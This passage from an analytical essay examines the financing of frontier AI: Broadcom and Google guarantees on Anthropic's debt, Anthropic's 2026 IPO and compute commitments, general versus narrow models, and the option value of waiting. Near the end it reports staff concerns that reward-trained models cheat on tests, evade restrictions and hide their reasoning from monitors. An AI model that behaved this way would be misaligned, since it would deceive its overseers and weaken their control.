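We also can't tell from the rates how likely the lenders think a default is. If B lenders expected to lose everything in a default and wanted no extra reward for taking risks, 2.75 points would compensate them for a chance of default of about 2.5% a year, or about 5% if they expected to recover half their money. Lenders normally want a reward for risk, so their actual estimates behind the 8.5% could be lower than either figure.

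The B tranche shows that some investors would lend against Anthropic's rent and Google's chips without a guarantee, at a rate a fast-growing company can afford. But they lent only $4.5 billion, and nobody knows whether the market would have supplied the other $30 billion without Broadcom, or at what price. Epoch AI's conclusion that finance isn't the immediate limit therefore depends on suppliers' willingness to share the risk.

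Broadcom has so far been willing to guarantee part of the debt. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a second deal, worth $63 billion, for chips and networking equipment that Anthropic will lease from 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of a Fortune article, describes a more limited guarantee for this deal. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and the equipment's sale price, up to about $43 billion. With $60 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. In the earlier deal, Broadcom backed 87% of the debt. The lower share suggests lenders have become more comfortable with Anthropic, although Broadcom may simply have refused to promise more.

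### Loans for the buildings

Google's role in financing the data centres that house the chips is similar to Broadcom's. Epoch AI traced about $15.2 billion of loans for five American sites with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. At each site, a developer sets up a project company that borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator. Fluidstack supplies the space to Anthropic. Google has promised the lenders partial protection if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

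The loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. By Epoch AI's figures for a typical large site, everything except the computing hardware costs about $14 billion per gigawatt. The loans would cover roughly three-quarters of that, and the developers would presumably pay the rest.

At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the project debt carries 7.75% interest, well above the rate on the A2-rated chip debt. Google's support there begins only when the lease does, so until then the lenders depend on the developer, TeraWulf, to finish the buildings. In return for promising this support, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

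### Anthropic's share sale and its commitments

Anthropic (2026) reports that its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, at $83 a share, raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Seven companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion in total before fees, 22% of it from companies that make AI chips or memory or rent out computing power.

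Anthropic needs the money because it has promised to buy or lease computing capacity that costs far more than its current income. Several totals for these promises appeared within five weeks. They differ because of their dates and how they count deals that either side could still cancel.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | at least $518 billion | six partners, from a confidential draft of the prospectus |
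| 26 October | $542 billion to $567 billion | Fortune's total from the public prospectus |
| 26 October | up to $807 billion | The New York Times' tally, including conditional deals |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in the amended prospectus |

The September figure comes from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Fortune's from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and the $807 billion from The Indian Express. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic had redacted the total in the first public version, so outsiders had to add it up themselves in October.

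The November total of $895.4 billion is the best one to use, but not all of it is firm. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of it is for deals that include a right to terminate or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own finance. That leaves about $682 billion that Anthropic can't easily escape. The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for deals without a fixed price, mostly for Google's chips.

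The contracts also differ in how firmly they commit Anthropic to spending. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and if it uses less than that amount of computing power, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Its agreement with Google, for at least $121.3 billion, has a similar minimum. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end them with 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027.

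Anthropic must pay about $69.8 billion in the year from 30 September 2026, and about $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Adding the proceeds of the share sale brings this to roughly $250 billion. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.96 billion, it would bring in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Together these sums would cover the payments and leave about $90 billion for staff, taxes and all other expenses.

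Anthropic doesn't need to keep growing at its past rate to pay its bills for the next four years, but it can't afford a large fall in revenue. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use and can cut back quickly. If they did, Anthropic would still owe most of what it has promised its suppliers. Roughly half of those commitments are due after 2030.

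### How much do customers pay?

Customers already pay most of Anthropic's costs. They paid it $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and growth figures in the same article imply that compute cost about $19 billion. In the third quarter, revenue covered 97% of operating costs, so outside investors are paying mainly for expansion. Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion over the nine months came mostly from a rise in the estimated value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which cost it no cash.

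OpenAI relies much more on investors. In the third quarter it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Customers covered a little under half of its costs, even before counting $2.6 billion of pay in shares.

In March 2026 investors committed a record $122 billion to OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion, as Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* reports. Amazon promised $50 billion, though $35 billion of that depended on future conditions. Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank promised $30 billion each.

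In its next sale, OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, then lowered its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By 12 November it had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The buyers included investment firms such as Coatue and T. Rowe Price, as well as state-linked investors from the Gulf. The $15 billion equals about four months of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss. OpenAI has also postponed its IPO, which observers now expect in 2027.

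OpenAI's new valuation was still 47% above March's, so investors hadn't lost interest, but they had become choosier about price. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that some were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion before its IPO, down from the roughly $2 trillion expected earlier. Anthropic still completed its very large share sale two weeks later.

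### Suppliers who finance their customers

Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Broadcom all sell computing power or chips to labs that they also invest in or whose debts they support. Critics call this circular financing, because some of the supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

In the simplest case, a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a lab's new shares and the lab spends the $10 billion on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but its cash has fallen by the cost of making the chips. In effect, it has swapped chips for part-ownership of the lab. This may be an excellent trade if the lab prospers, but the sale is weak evidence of what anyone else would pay for the chips.

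Some investments in AI companies are tied to computing capacity. When Amazon invested in OpenAI, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Amazon's chips. Amazon has also put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion in further financing, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity.

Broadcom has gone furthest by agreeing, besides its guarantees, to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its equipment. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* calculates that this could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion lease. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found from the contract that Anthropic would never receive the money in cash. Interest at 9% a year is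 added to the debt every quarter, so a dollar of rent postponed for five years would grow to $1.56. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate on new notes rises to 13%, and a dollar postponed on those notes would grow to $1.90. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Anthropic didn't expect to issue any of these notes before its IPO.

#### The case that it hides risk

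The main worry is that the guarantor and the borrower could get into financial trouble at the same time. Lenders accept a low rate on Anthropic's chips because Broadcom is a large, established company. But Anthropic will probably be Broadcom's biggest customer for AI computing in 2027, so if it defaulted, Broadcom would lose a large part of its sales just as the lenders asked it to pay. The reported limits on Broadcom's two guarantees, plus the full $42 billion of notes, add up to $114 billion, close to the roughly $115 billion of AI chip revenue Broadcom expects in its 2027 financial year. The full amount would probably never be at risk at once, since Broadcom's exposure under the guarantees falls as Anthropic pays rent, but losing even a third of it would hurt Broadcom.

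The collateral might also fail to protect lenders. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA points out that TPUs are harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to another customer, because fewer companies are set up to use them. If Anthropic defaulted, the cause might also have reduced demand for AI chips in general.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, argues that suppliers' guarantees can make each lender safer while concentrating risk in the financial system as a whole. Bloomberg counted about $70 billion of such guarantees by AI companies in August, according to The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips*. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission have also agreed that investments backed by data centres are not covered by the rules requiring those who package loans for investors to keep part of the risk.

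Suppliers that invest in their customers can also report higher profits when those investments rise in value. By early 2026 Amazon's holdings in Anthropic had a paper value of $74.2 billion, and Fortune (2026) reports that gains on them had already raised Amazon's reported results. A shareholder who looked only at total profit could mistake a rise in Anthropic's valuation for an improvement in Amazon's business with its customers overall.

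#### The case that it is ordinary vendor credit

Car and aircraft manufacturers have long helped their customers borrow. A supplier knows what its equipment is worth and can often find another user for it, so it can take a risk that a bank would refuse or charge more for. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson thinks Broadcom has to offer this kind of support to compete with Nvidia, which also backs financing for some of its large customers.

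Banks and investment funds supply the cash in the two big chip deals, so the financing isn't circular. Broadcom pays only after a default and only up to a limit, and the B lenders have no guarantee. Customers outside the AI industry also buy what the chips produce. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, and the $33.24 billion of revenue would be hard to explain if Broadcom were the only one paying for its chips.

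The defenders are right about where the cash comes from, and the deals are less secret than the critics sometimes suggest. Anthropic has published its main contracts and warned investors that Broadcom's double role creates potential conflicts of interest. But it redacted much of the commercial detail, including chip prices and the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding, so outsiders can't calculate exactly when support would shrink or become more expensive.

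But the critics' point about shared losses holds even if every contract is public. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co describes "quite a concentrated bet" on whether two companies can earn enough to support all this financing. While Anthropic and OpenAI grow, their suppliers' shares rise, lenders trust the guarantees, and the next data centre can be financed more cheaply than the labs could manage alone. If either lab faltered, its suppliers would lose sales, might have to honour guarantees, and would have less to lend to the lab's competitors. Supplier finance therefore probably makes spending on computing power happen sooner, but also fall more sharply if revenue disappoints.

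## Why would anyone pay for a general system rather than many narrow ones?

The businesses that pay for Claude or ChatGPT want help with particular jobs, such as debugging a program or summarising a contract. None of them needs a system that can do nearly all cognitive work, so a developer that cared only about profit might build a separate AI system for each valuable job instead of a general one.

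### Drexler's alternative to a single agent

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people value an AI system for the services it delivers, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. When customers want something new, developers need to build it quickly, which they can do by automating AI research and development. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of task-focused systems, some of which build new systems on request. Developers would combine these systems into larger products, such as a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions using separate components for vision, planning and speech. Drexler concludes that the practical incentives to build "AGI agents" would then be "surprisingly weak".

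Drexler uses "AGI agent" to mean a single system that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. He accepts that people will want general capability, and argues only that nobody needs to pack it into one agent. But he still expects AGI agents to appear unless someone prevents them, because so many people want to build one. A complete set of services behind one interface would also count as general AI, and somebody would have to fund all of it. The more serious doubt about funding is that firms might build only the profitable services.

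Drexler also mentions the criticism that the services model would be expensive because it requires developing so many separate systems. Developers can avoid some of this cost by reusing and combining components. But language models have since made the criticism stronger, because a single trained model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions.

### When one general system is cheaper

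A firm has economies of scope when making several products together costs less than making each one separately. A Macmillan textbook measures them by subtracting the joint cost from the total of the separate costs, so a positive result favours joint production. The result can change with the quantity of each product.

In AI, the main shared cost is developing the model. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of a language model that can plan holidays and check code for errors with only minor changes, and predicts that this kind of sharing will bring very large savings.

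A general model can also earn money from uses its developer never planned. In 2025 most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API, the connection that lets other companies build Claude into their own products, as Amodei explained in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Those companies decide what to use the model for, so Anthropic doesn't have to predict which uses will sell. Finally, a general model can do jobs that are too small to justify a system of their own. It pays to build one when:

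cost of the general system < cost of the narrow systems it replaces + value of jobs too small for their own system + value of unplanned uses

Suppose a developer could earn $100 billion from 100 tasks. A narrow system costs $0.5 billion per task. A general system that does all 100 costs $40 billion and earns another $5 billion from unplanned uses. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Every task worth $1 billion | Five tasks worth $18 billion each, the other 95 worth $10 billion together |
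|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems worth building | 100 | 5 |
| Revenue from narrow systems | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| Cost of narrow systems | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Profit from narrow systems | $50 billion | $87.5 billion |
| Profit from the general system | $65 billion | $65 billion |

When every task is worth the same, the general system earns $15 billion more than the narrow ones. When five tasks account for 90% of the value, a narrow developer builds systems for only those five, since each of the other tasks would bring in only about $105 million. The narrow developer then earns $22.5 billion more than the general one, and unplanned uses would have to be worth over $27.5 billion for the general system to earn more.

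Some real markets look like the second column. Choosing which posts and advertisements people see is valuable enough to justify dedicated systems, which probably account for much of the AI compute outside the frontier labs. Chip designers faced a similar choice. According to *Arch2030* (2016), specialised hardware could be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as software on a general-purpose chip, but it had succeeded commercially only in enormous markets such as video games.

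The choice also depends on how fast general systems improve. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, compare a specialised chip's head start with the time general chips take to catch up. The performance per dollar of general chips rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but less than 10% a year after 2008. A specialised chip that started out five times as good would lose its lead in about 4 years at the faster rate, but in about 17 years at 10% a year. Google's TPUs are one result of that slowdown. General AI models are still improving quickly, so a narrow competitor has little time to earn back its cost.

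### Do specialised models compete?

In medicine, direct comparisons have produced mixed results. Microsoft's *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) found that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, easily beat Med-PaLM 2, a model trained for medicine, on medical question sets. For medical images, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialised models often did better on the kinds of image they had been trained on, while general models did better on unfamiliar kinds.

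A newer test favours the specialised system. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues had 149 American physicians compare unlabelled pairs of answers to real clinical questions. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, the specialised tool OpenEvidence scored 25 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about −2 and GPT-5.5 scored −21. However, OpenEvidence ran the survey, its own users had supplied the questions, and only about 1% of the physicians it invited completed the test. Its lead shrank to 14 points on questions from an outside benchmark. Feng and colleagues also discuss a smaller study in which general models beat OpenEvidence, but those questions came from a workplace version of ChatGPT, so in both studies the winners were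 answering questions from their own kind of user.

Specialised models also compete on price. Fireworks AI adapts open-weight models, which anyone can download, to the needs of particular businesses. According to Inc. Russia, the company said in July 2026 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. That is about 2% of Anthropic's figure for May. Its co-founder Chenyu Zhao says that an expensive model makes sense when a company launches a product, but that adapting a cheaper one becomes worthwhile once the product has 10,000 to 100,000 users, when the AI bill can reach $10,000 to $100,000 a month. Many customers send difficult problems to a powerful model and routine work to a cheap one. An executive at the software company Zoho describes a similar trend in Khaleej Times' *Why smaller AI models are gaining ground in enterprise software* (2026). Both men stand to gain from the trend,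 but the cost argument is sound, and frontier labs could lose revenue from routine work.

The Fireworks example is weaker evidence that narrow systems can replace general ones, because the open-weight models Fireworks adapts are mostly general models that someone had already paid to develop.

General models can also make narrow tools much cheaper to build. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to write specialised programs for SAT, a logic problem that many engineering and mathematical problems can be converted into. The agent wrote a separate program for each of 189 families of SAT problems. On average, each program cost $37 and took an hour and a half to write. The programs were on average five times as fast as leading general-purpose ones, even including the time to check their answers. This is close to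 Drexler's picture of systems that build other systems on request, except that a general model does the building. The method needs results that a computer can easily measure and check, which rules out much office work.

### Are the last tasks worth paying for?

A company whose AI already did most software and office work could still have reason to pay for extending it to the rest, because the remaining market could be very large. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic in effect put its potential market at $40 trillion, the value of the world's knowledge work in 2025. If AI could do all but a tenth of that work by value, the remaining tenth would be worth $4 trillion a year. A developer that collected 5% of this would earn $200 billion a year, enough to cover the full annual cost of more than 20 one-gigawatt data centres.

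Whether anyone would pursue that money depends on whether the last tasks share an obstacle. If they all required an AI that could learn on the job, one advance might open the whole market. But suppose they consisted of 1,000 specialities, each needing $1 billion for its own data collection and testing. Each would bring in $200 million a year, so the developer would need five years to recover the investment, even without counting running costs. Many companies would rather spend the money improving a product that already sells. Ewan McMillan, the founder of an AI company, argues in TechRadar's *Building the case for specialized AI* that labs concentrate on what millions of people do, such as writing emails, and have less reason to serve the specific work of a quarry or a peatland charity.

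The last tasks to be automated could also be worth more than their share of working time suggests. Suppose ten employees each earn $100,000, and an AI can do 90% of their work. If one person could handle everything left over, the employer would save $900,000, and automating the last 10% would save only another $100,000. But if the leftover tasks came up unpredictably and required someone who knew each case, the employer might have to keep five people. Automating the last 10% would then save $500,000, half the original wage bill. These employers would pay a lot for an AI that could do the remaining tasks too.

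### General AI as a by-product

Perhaps nobody has to decide to fund general AI. Labs train models to sell more help with software and office work, and the revenue pays for better models. If each new model also improves at other things, this cycle could eventually produce generality as a by-product. Thompson and Spanuth describe a similar cycle in general-purpose chips, where better chips attracted new industries, whose purchases financed further improvements.

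Anthropic's recent finances fit this view quite well. The company told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive (The Indian Express, *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). Compute and infrastructure cost 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% a year later (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*).

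Much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses that use Claude for software and office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* adds that an early focus on coding helped attract them. Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, had annualised revenue of over $200 million in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025), and over $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic put its total annualised revenue at $14 billion that February, so Claude Code's share had risen from about 4% to about 18%. Coding as a whole brings in more, because other companies' programming tools also run on Claude.

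General models can sell well even when, as in the worked example, there is so much money in coding that it would seem to favour a narrow model. The coding tool Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, increased its annualised revenue tenfold to $500 million by June 2025 while using Anthropic's general models. One plausible reason is that programming isn't very narrow. A useful programmer has to understand vague requests and the business the software is for, so a lab that wants to sell better coding help has a reason to pay for broader ability.

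The cycle started with investors' money rather than sales. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten times its revenue on compute, and investors covered the difference because they expected sales to grow far beyond that year's level. OpenAI's customers still pay less than half of its costs.

The cycle could also stall before it produces general AI. Anthropic's revenue grew 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only about 45% from the second to the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is nearing saturation. If so, Anthropic would have a strong reason to expand into other kinds of work, because it has promised its suppliers so much money, but it would have less cash to fund the expansion. Thompson and Spanuth warn that the chip cycle can run in reverse, as slower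 improvement weakens sales and leaves less money for the next generation of chips.

### Paying only for AI research

A lab might also get general AI by funding a single application, automating AI research. Drexler argues that developers could automate this work piece by piece with specialised tools, and that the resulting technology could then supply almost any service people asked for. The lab would be its own customer, so it wouldn't need to find buyers who wanted generality. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. Getting the same results for half the money would have saved it about $3 billion.

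Anthropic has told investors that it is trying to use AI to build better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making this "closing the loop" the core of the business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Inc. Russia reports that in the amended prospectus, the company warned that AI could soon speed up its research sharply, though it judged that no existing model had reached that point. Investors who bought the shares therefore helped fund automated AI research, whatever they thought about general AI.

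This route is cheaper only if AI research is a narrow target. Some of that research, such as making training code run faster, has results that a computer can measure, so it suits the method that Green and colleagues used. But researchers also have to choose promising questions and interpret confusing experiments. A system that could do all of that might already need most of the abilities of general AI, and would then cost about as much to develop.

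## When does uncertainty about the payoff make investors wait?

An investor who expects a large AI project to earn back its cost may still have good reason to wait. If the money can't be recovered once spent, and the investor will learn more next year about what it would buy, keeping the money can be worth more than investing it now.

### Net present value and what it leaves out

Companies usually judge a project by its net present value (NPV), which is what they expect it to earn, converted into today's money, minus what it costs. The conversion uses a discount rate, the yearly return the money could earn elsewhere at similar risk. At a rate of 10%, a payment of $110 next year is worth $100 today. The standard rule is to invest whenever NPV is positive.

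Suppose a lab can spend $100 million on a project that returns $300 million next year with probability 0.4 and only $20 million with probability 0.6. In millions of dollars:

NPV of investing now = (0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 20) ÷ 1.1 − 100 = 20

The rule favours investing. But suppose the lab will find out within a year which case holds, and can still invest then on the same terms. In the bad case it keeps its money. In the good case it spends 100 next year and collects 300 a year after that:

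value of waiting = 0.4 × (300 ÷ 1.1 − 100) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 63

Waiting a year is worth 43 more than investing now, so the lab does better to delay even though the project is already profitable. This difference is the option value of waiting. Waiting avoids a loss of 82 in the bad case, which has a probability of 0.6, for an expected saving of 49. It also delays a profit of 173 in the good case, which has a probability of 0.4, at an expected cost of about 6.

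The NPV rule fails here because it compares investing today with never investing, and leaves out the lab's option to invest later. Pindyck (2005) argues that a firm gives up the option to wait when it invests, and should count the loss of that option as a cost, like the price of a factory. Investing today then costs 163 (the 100 the lab spends plus the 63 it could have had by waiting) and brings in only 120.

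With these payoffs, the lab can expect a profit if the good case has a probability above 32%, but investing now is better than waiting only if that probability is above 84%.

### How big does the margin have to be?

Waiting has value when a firm can delay spending that it can't recover, as Pindyck explained in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). Dixit and Pindyck developed the theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* cites the textbook for the point that, when a firm can delay an investment, the net present value rule gives the right timing only if the firm can also reverse the investment.

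Spending on AI chips is partly reversible, because the owner can sell the chips or rent them out. If the lab in the example could recover an extra 60 in the bad case, investing now would be worth 53, and the advantage of waiting would shrink from 43 to 10. But a general fall in demand for AI would also lower the chips' resale price, just as it would lower the value of the lenders' collateral.

News about a business usually arrives gradually, unlike in the example. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let a project's value move up and down at random, much as a share price does, and calculated how far it should exceed the cost before a company invests. They found that under reasonable assumptions the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. For a fixed cost and an opportunity that never expires, the rule is:

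invest when value ÷ cost ≥ b ÷ (b − 1), where ½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = r

Here σ measures how much the project's value varies from year to year, α is its expected growth rate, r is the discount rate, and b is the positive solution of the second equation.

An earlier version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982), includes an example with σ² = 0.02 (variation of about 14% a year), no expected growth and a discount rate of 2%. Then b and the required ratio of value to cost are both 2. A project with an NPV of zero is still worth 25 cents for every dollar of its cost, because the company may want to invest in it later. If the project's value tends to fall by 5% a year, the 25 cents shrinks to 6.3 cents and the required ratio falls to about 1.19, because the project is likely to lose value while the company waits.

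AI projects are much more uncertain than this. If variation were 50% a year and the discount rate were 10%, the required ratio would be about 2.9. Competition reduces the required ratio. In the original example, a 10% yearly chance that a rival makes the project worthless lowers it from 2 to 1.33.

There is some evidence that companies behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity with the copper price at which the theory predicts they would, and finds that the theory explains both the timing and the size of the investments well. Copper companies can estimate σ from long price records. AI companies have only a few years of sales, and a single model release can suddenly change a lab's prospects, so a calculated ratio such as 2.9 is only an illustration.

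### What does a year's wait reveal?

Waiting is worthwhile only if investors can learn something useful without having to pay for it. The main uncertainties about AI differ in whether they meet this condition: whether more compute will bring the missing capabilities, whether customers will pay, how fast chips lose value, whether a lab can release what it has trained, and what liability and regulation will cost.

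Waiting is least useful for learning what more compute can do. Nobody will find out whether a training run ten times as large would solve continuous learning, one of the problems Hassabis listed, until somebody pays for the run. A company could let a competitor go first, but it might learn that the run worked without learning much about how.

Investors who wait can learn more about customers. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that many of the businesses its writer knows still use AI for basic jobs that older models could handle, along with a handful of agents. Another year or two should show whether large companies will trust AI with their central operations. Anthropic's forecast depends on this, because the company reportedly expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, about four times its annualised revenue when the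 forecast leaked.

Improvements in chips give investors a reason to wait even if they expect no news about the payoff. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, equipment that costs 100 today will cost about 67 next year for the same performance. In the worked example, that saving raises the value of waiting from 63 to 75. But labs can't count on the saving, because suppliers can charge more when capacity is scarce. Anthropic already pays a premium for compute it buys at short notice. The pace of improvement is also uncertain. A buyer who signs a five-year lease gains if improvement slows, but loses if chips improve faster than expected, because competitors will soon be able to do the same work more cheaply.

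### Ordering compute ahead of demand

A lab that waits for customers before it orders compute won't be able to serve them when they come. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and a new data centre takes even longer. Observer describes the risk that Anthropic will lose sales if the data centres are late or pay for idle computers if the customers are late.

Amodei has worried more about buying too much compute. Axios reported that he said there was "no hedge on earth" against overbuying, which could bankrupt Anthropic if demand fell short, and signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term. OpenAI took the opposite view. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* describes a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called Anthropic's failure to buy enough compute a "strategic misstep".

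Anthropic's forecasts turned out too low. AI Productivity, citing CNBC, reports that Amodei said the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth going into early 2026 and that demand was eight times higher than that. The figure probably describes a short burst of growth converted to a yearly rate, but even the 14-fold growth in the company's accounts exceeded the plan. When Anthropic limited use at busy times, OpenAI offered to double its own usage limits.

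A simple calculation shows how much confidence a lab needs before it orders more. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. If another dollar of compute would earn the same when customers wanted it and nothing when they didn't, then:

chance of selling it needed to break even = 1 ÷ 2.08 ≈ 48%

At that rate, a lab should order somewhat more than it expects to need. But if competition halved its prices, a dollar of compute would bring in only $1.04, and the lab would need to be 96% sure of selling it. This calculation leaves out other costs and treats unsold compute as worthless, although a lab could use it for research. Still, an order that makes sense at today's prices could ruin the lab if prices fell. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns of this risk in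 its prospectus.

The danger is greater because customers can change their plans much faster than Anthropic can. Anthropic now offers large customers discounts if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, according to Kahn. That was about 2% of the at least $475 billion of cloud computing it had promised to buy by October.

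A lab that orders too little computing capacity can offset part of the loss by charging more when demand exceeds its supply. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* expects higher prices to resolve the shortage eventually. But raising prices doesn't help a lab that can't find capacity for its research. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors its cloud suppliers also compete with it and could put their own computing needs first.

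Anthropic's behaviour over the past year looks much like the best strategy under the theory. It held back while demand was uncertain, then committed once customers had arrived. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, and Tom's Hardware counts about $245 billion of further minimums and leases after that. Because it waited, it frustrated some customers and bought some expensive short-term compute. However, strong demand in 2026 is only partial evidence about demand in the 2030s, when many of these payments fall due.

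### What if the lab can't release the model?

A lab may train a powerful model and then find that it can't safely sell it. In the worked example, suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the lab can't release a successful model, in which case it earns only 20, as in the bad case. The probability of the good outcome falls from 0.4 to 0.32, and NPV falls from 20 to just below zero. If the lab would learn within a year whether it could release the model, waiting would still be worth about 50.

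Labs now face this problem in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" danger level in the company's safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and even whether to keep training new ones. They worried that training by reward teaches advanced models to cheat on tests and get around restrictions, and that some models now hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

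OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back for safety even at a commercial cost, and it had already delayed the main training of a recent model to strengthen security, as Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports.

Governments can also stop sales. In June, Anthropic withdrew access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a US Commerce Department directive, and OpenAI planned a limited release of its next model after a request from the Trump administration, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

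So far these delays have been short. By October, OpenAI had launched Astra and Anthropic was selling a successor to Fable 5. A lab can also benefit from a model it never sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use the unreleased "Model 2" for programming and generating training data. (Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models it never meant to release, so safety may not be why it stayed internal.) Investors would lose much more if a lab had to keep several generations of models to itself, because internal use brings in no customer revenue to pay for the compute.

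OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 is weak evidence that safety concerns reduce spending. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety as the reason, and called even a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Postponing a listing delays access to a large pool of money, but OpenAI went on raising money privately. It also had financial reasons to wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* describes a sharp fall in share prices that led other companies to delay their listings too.

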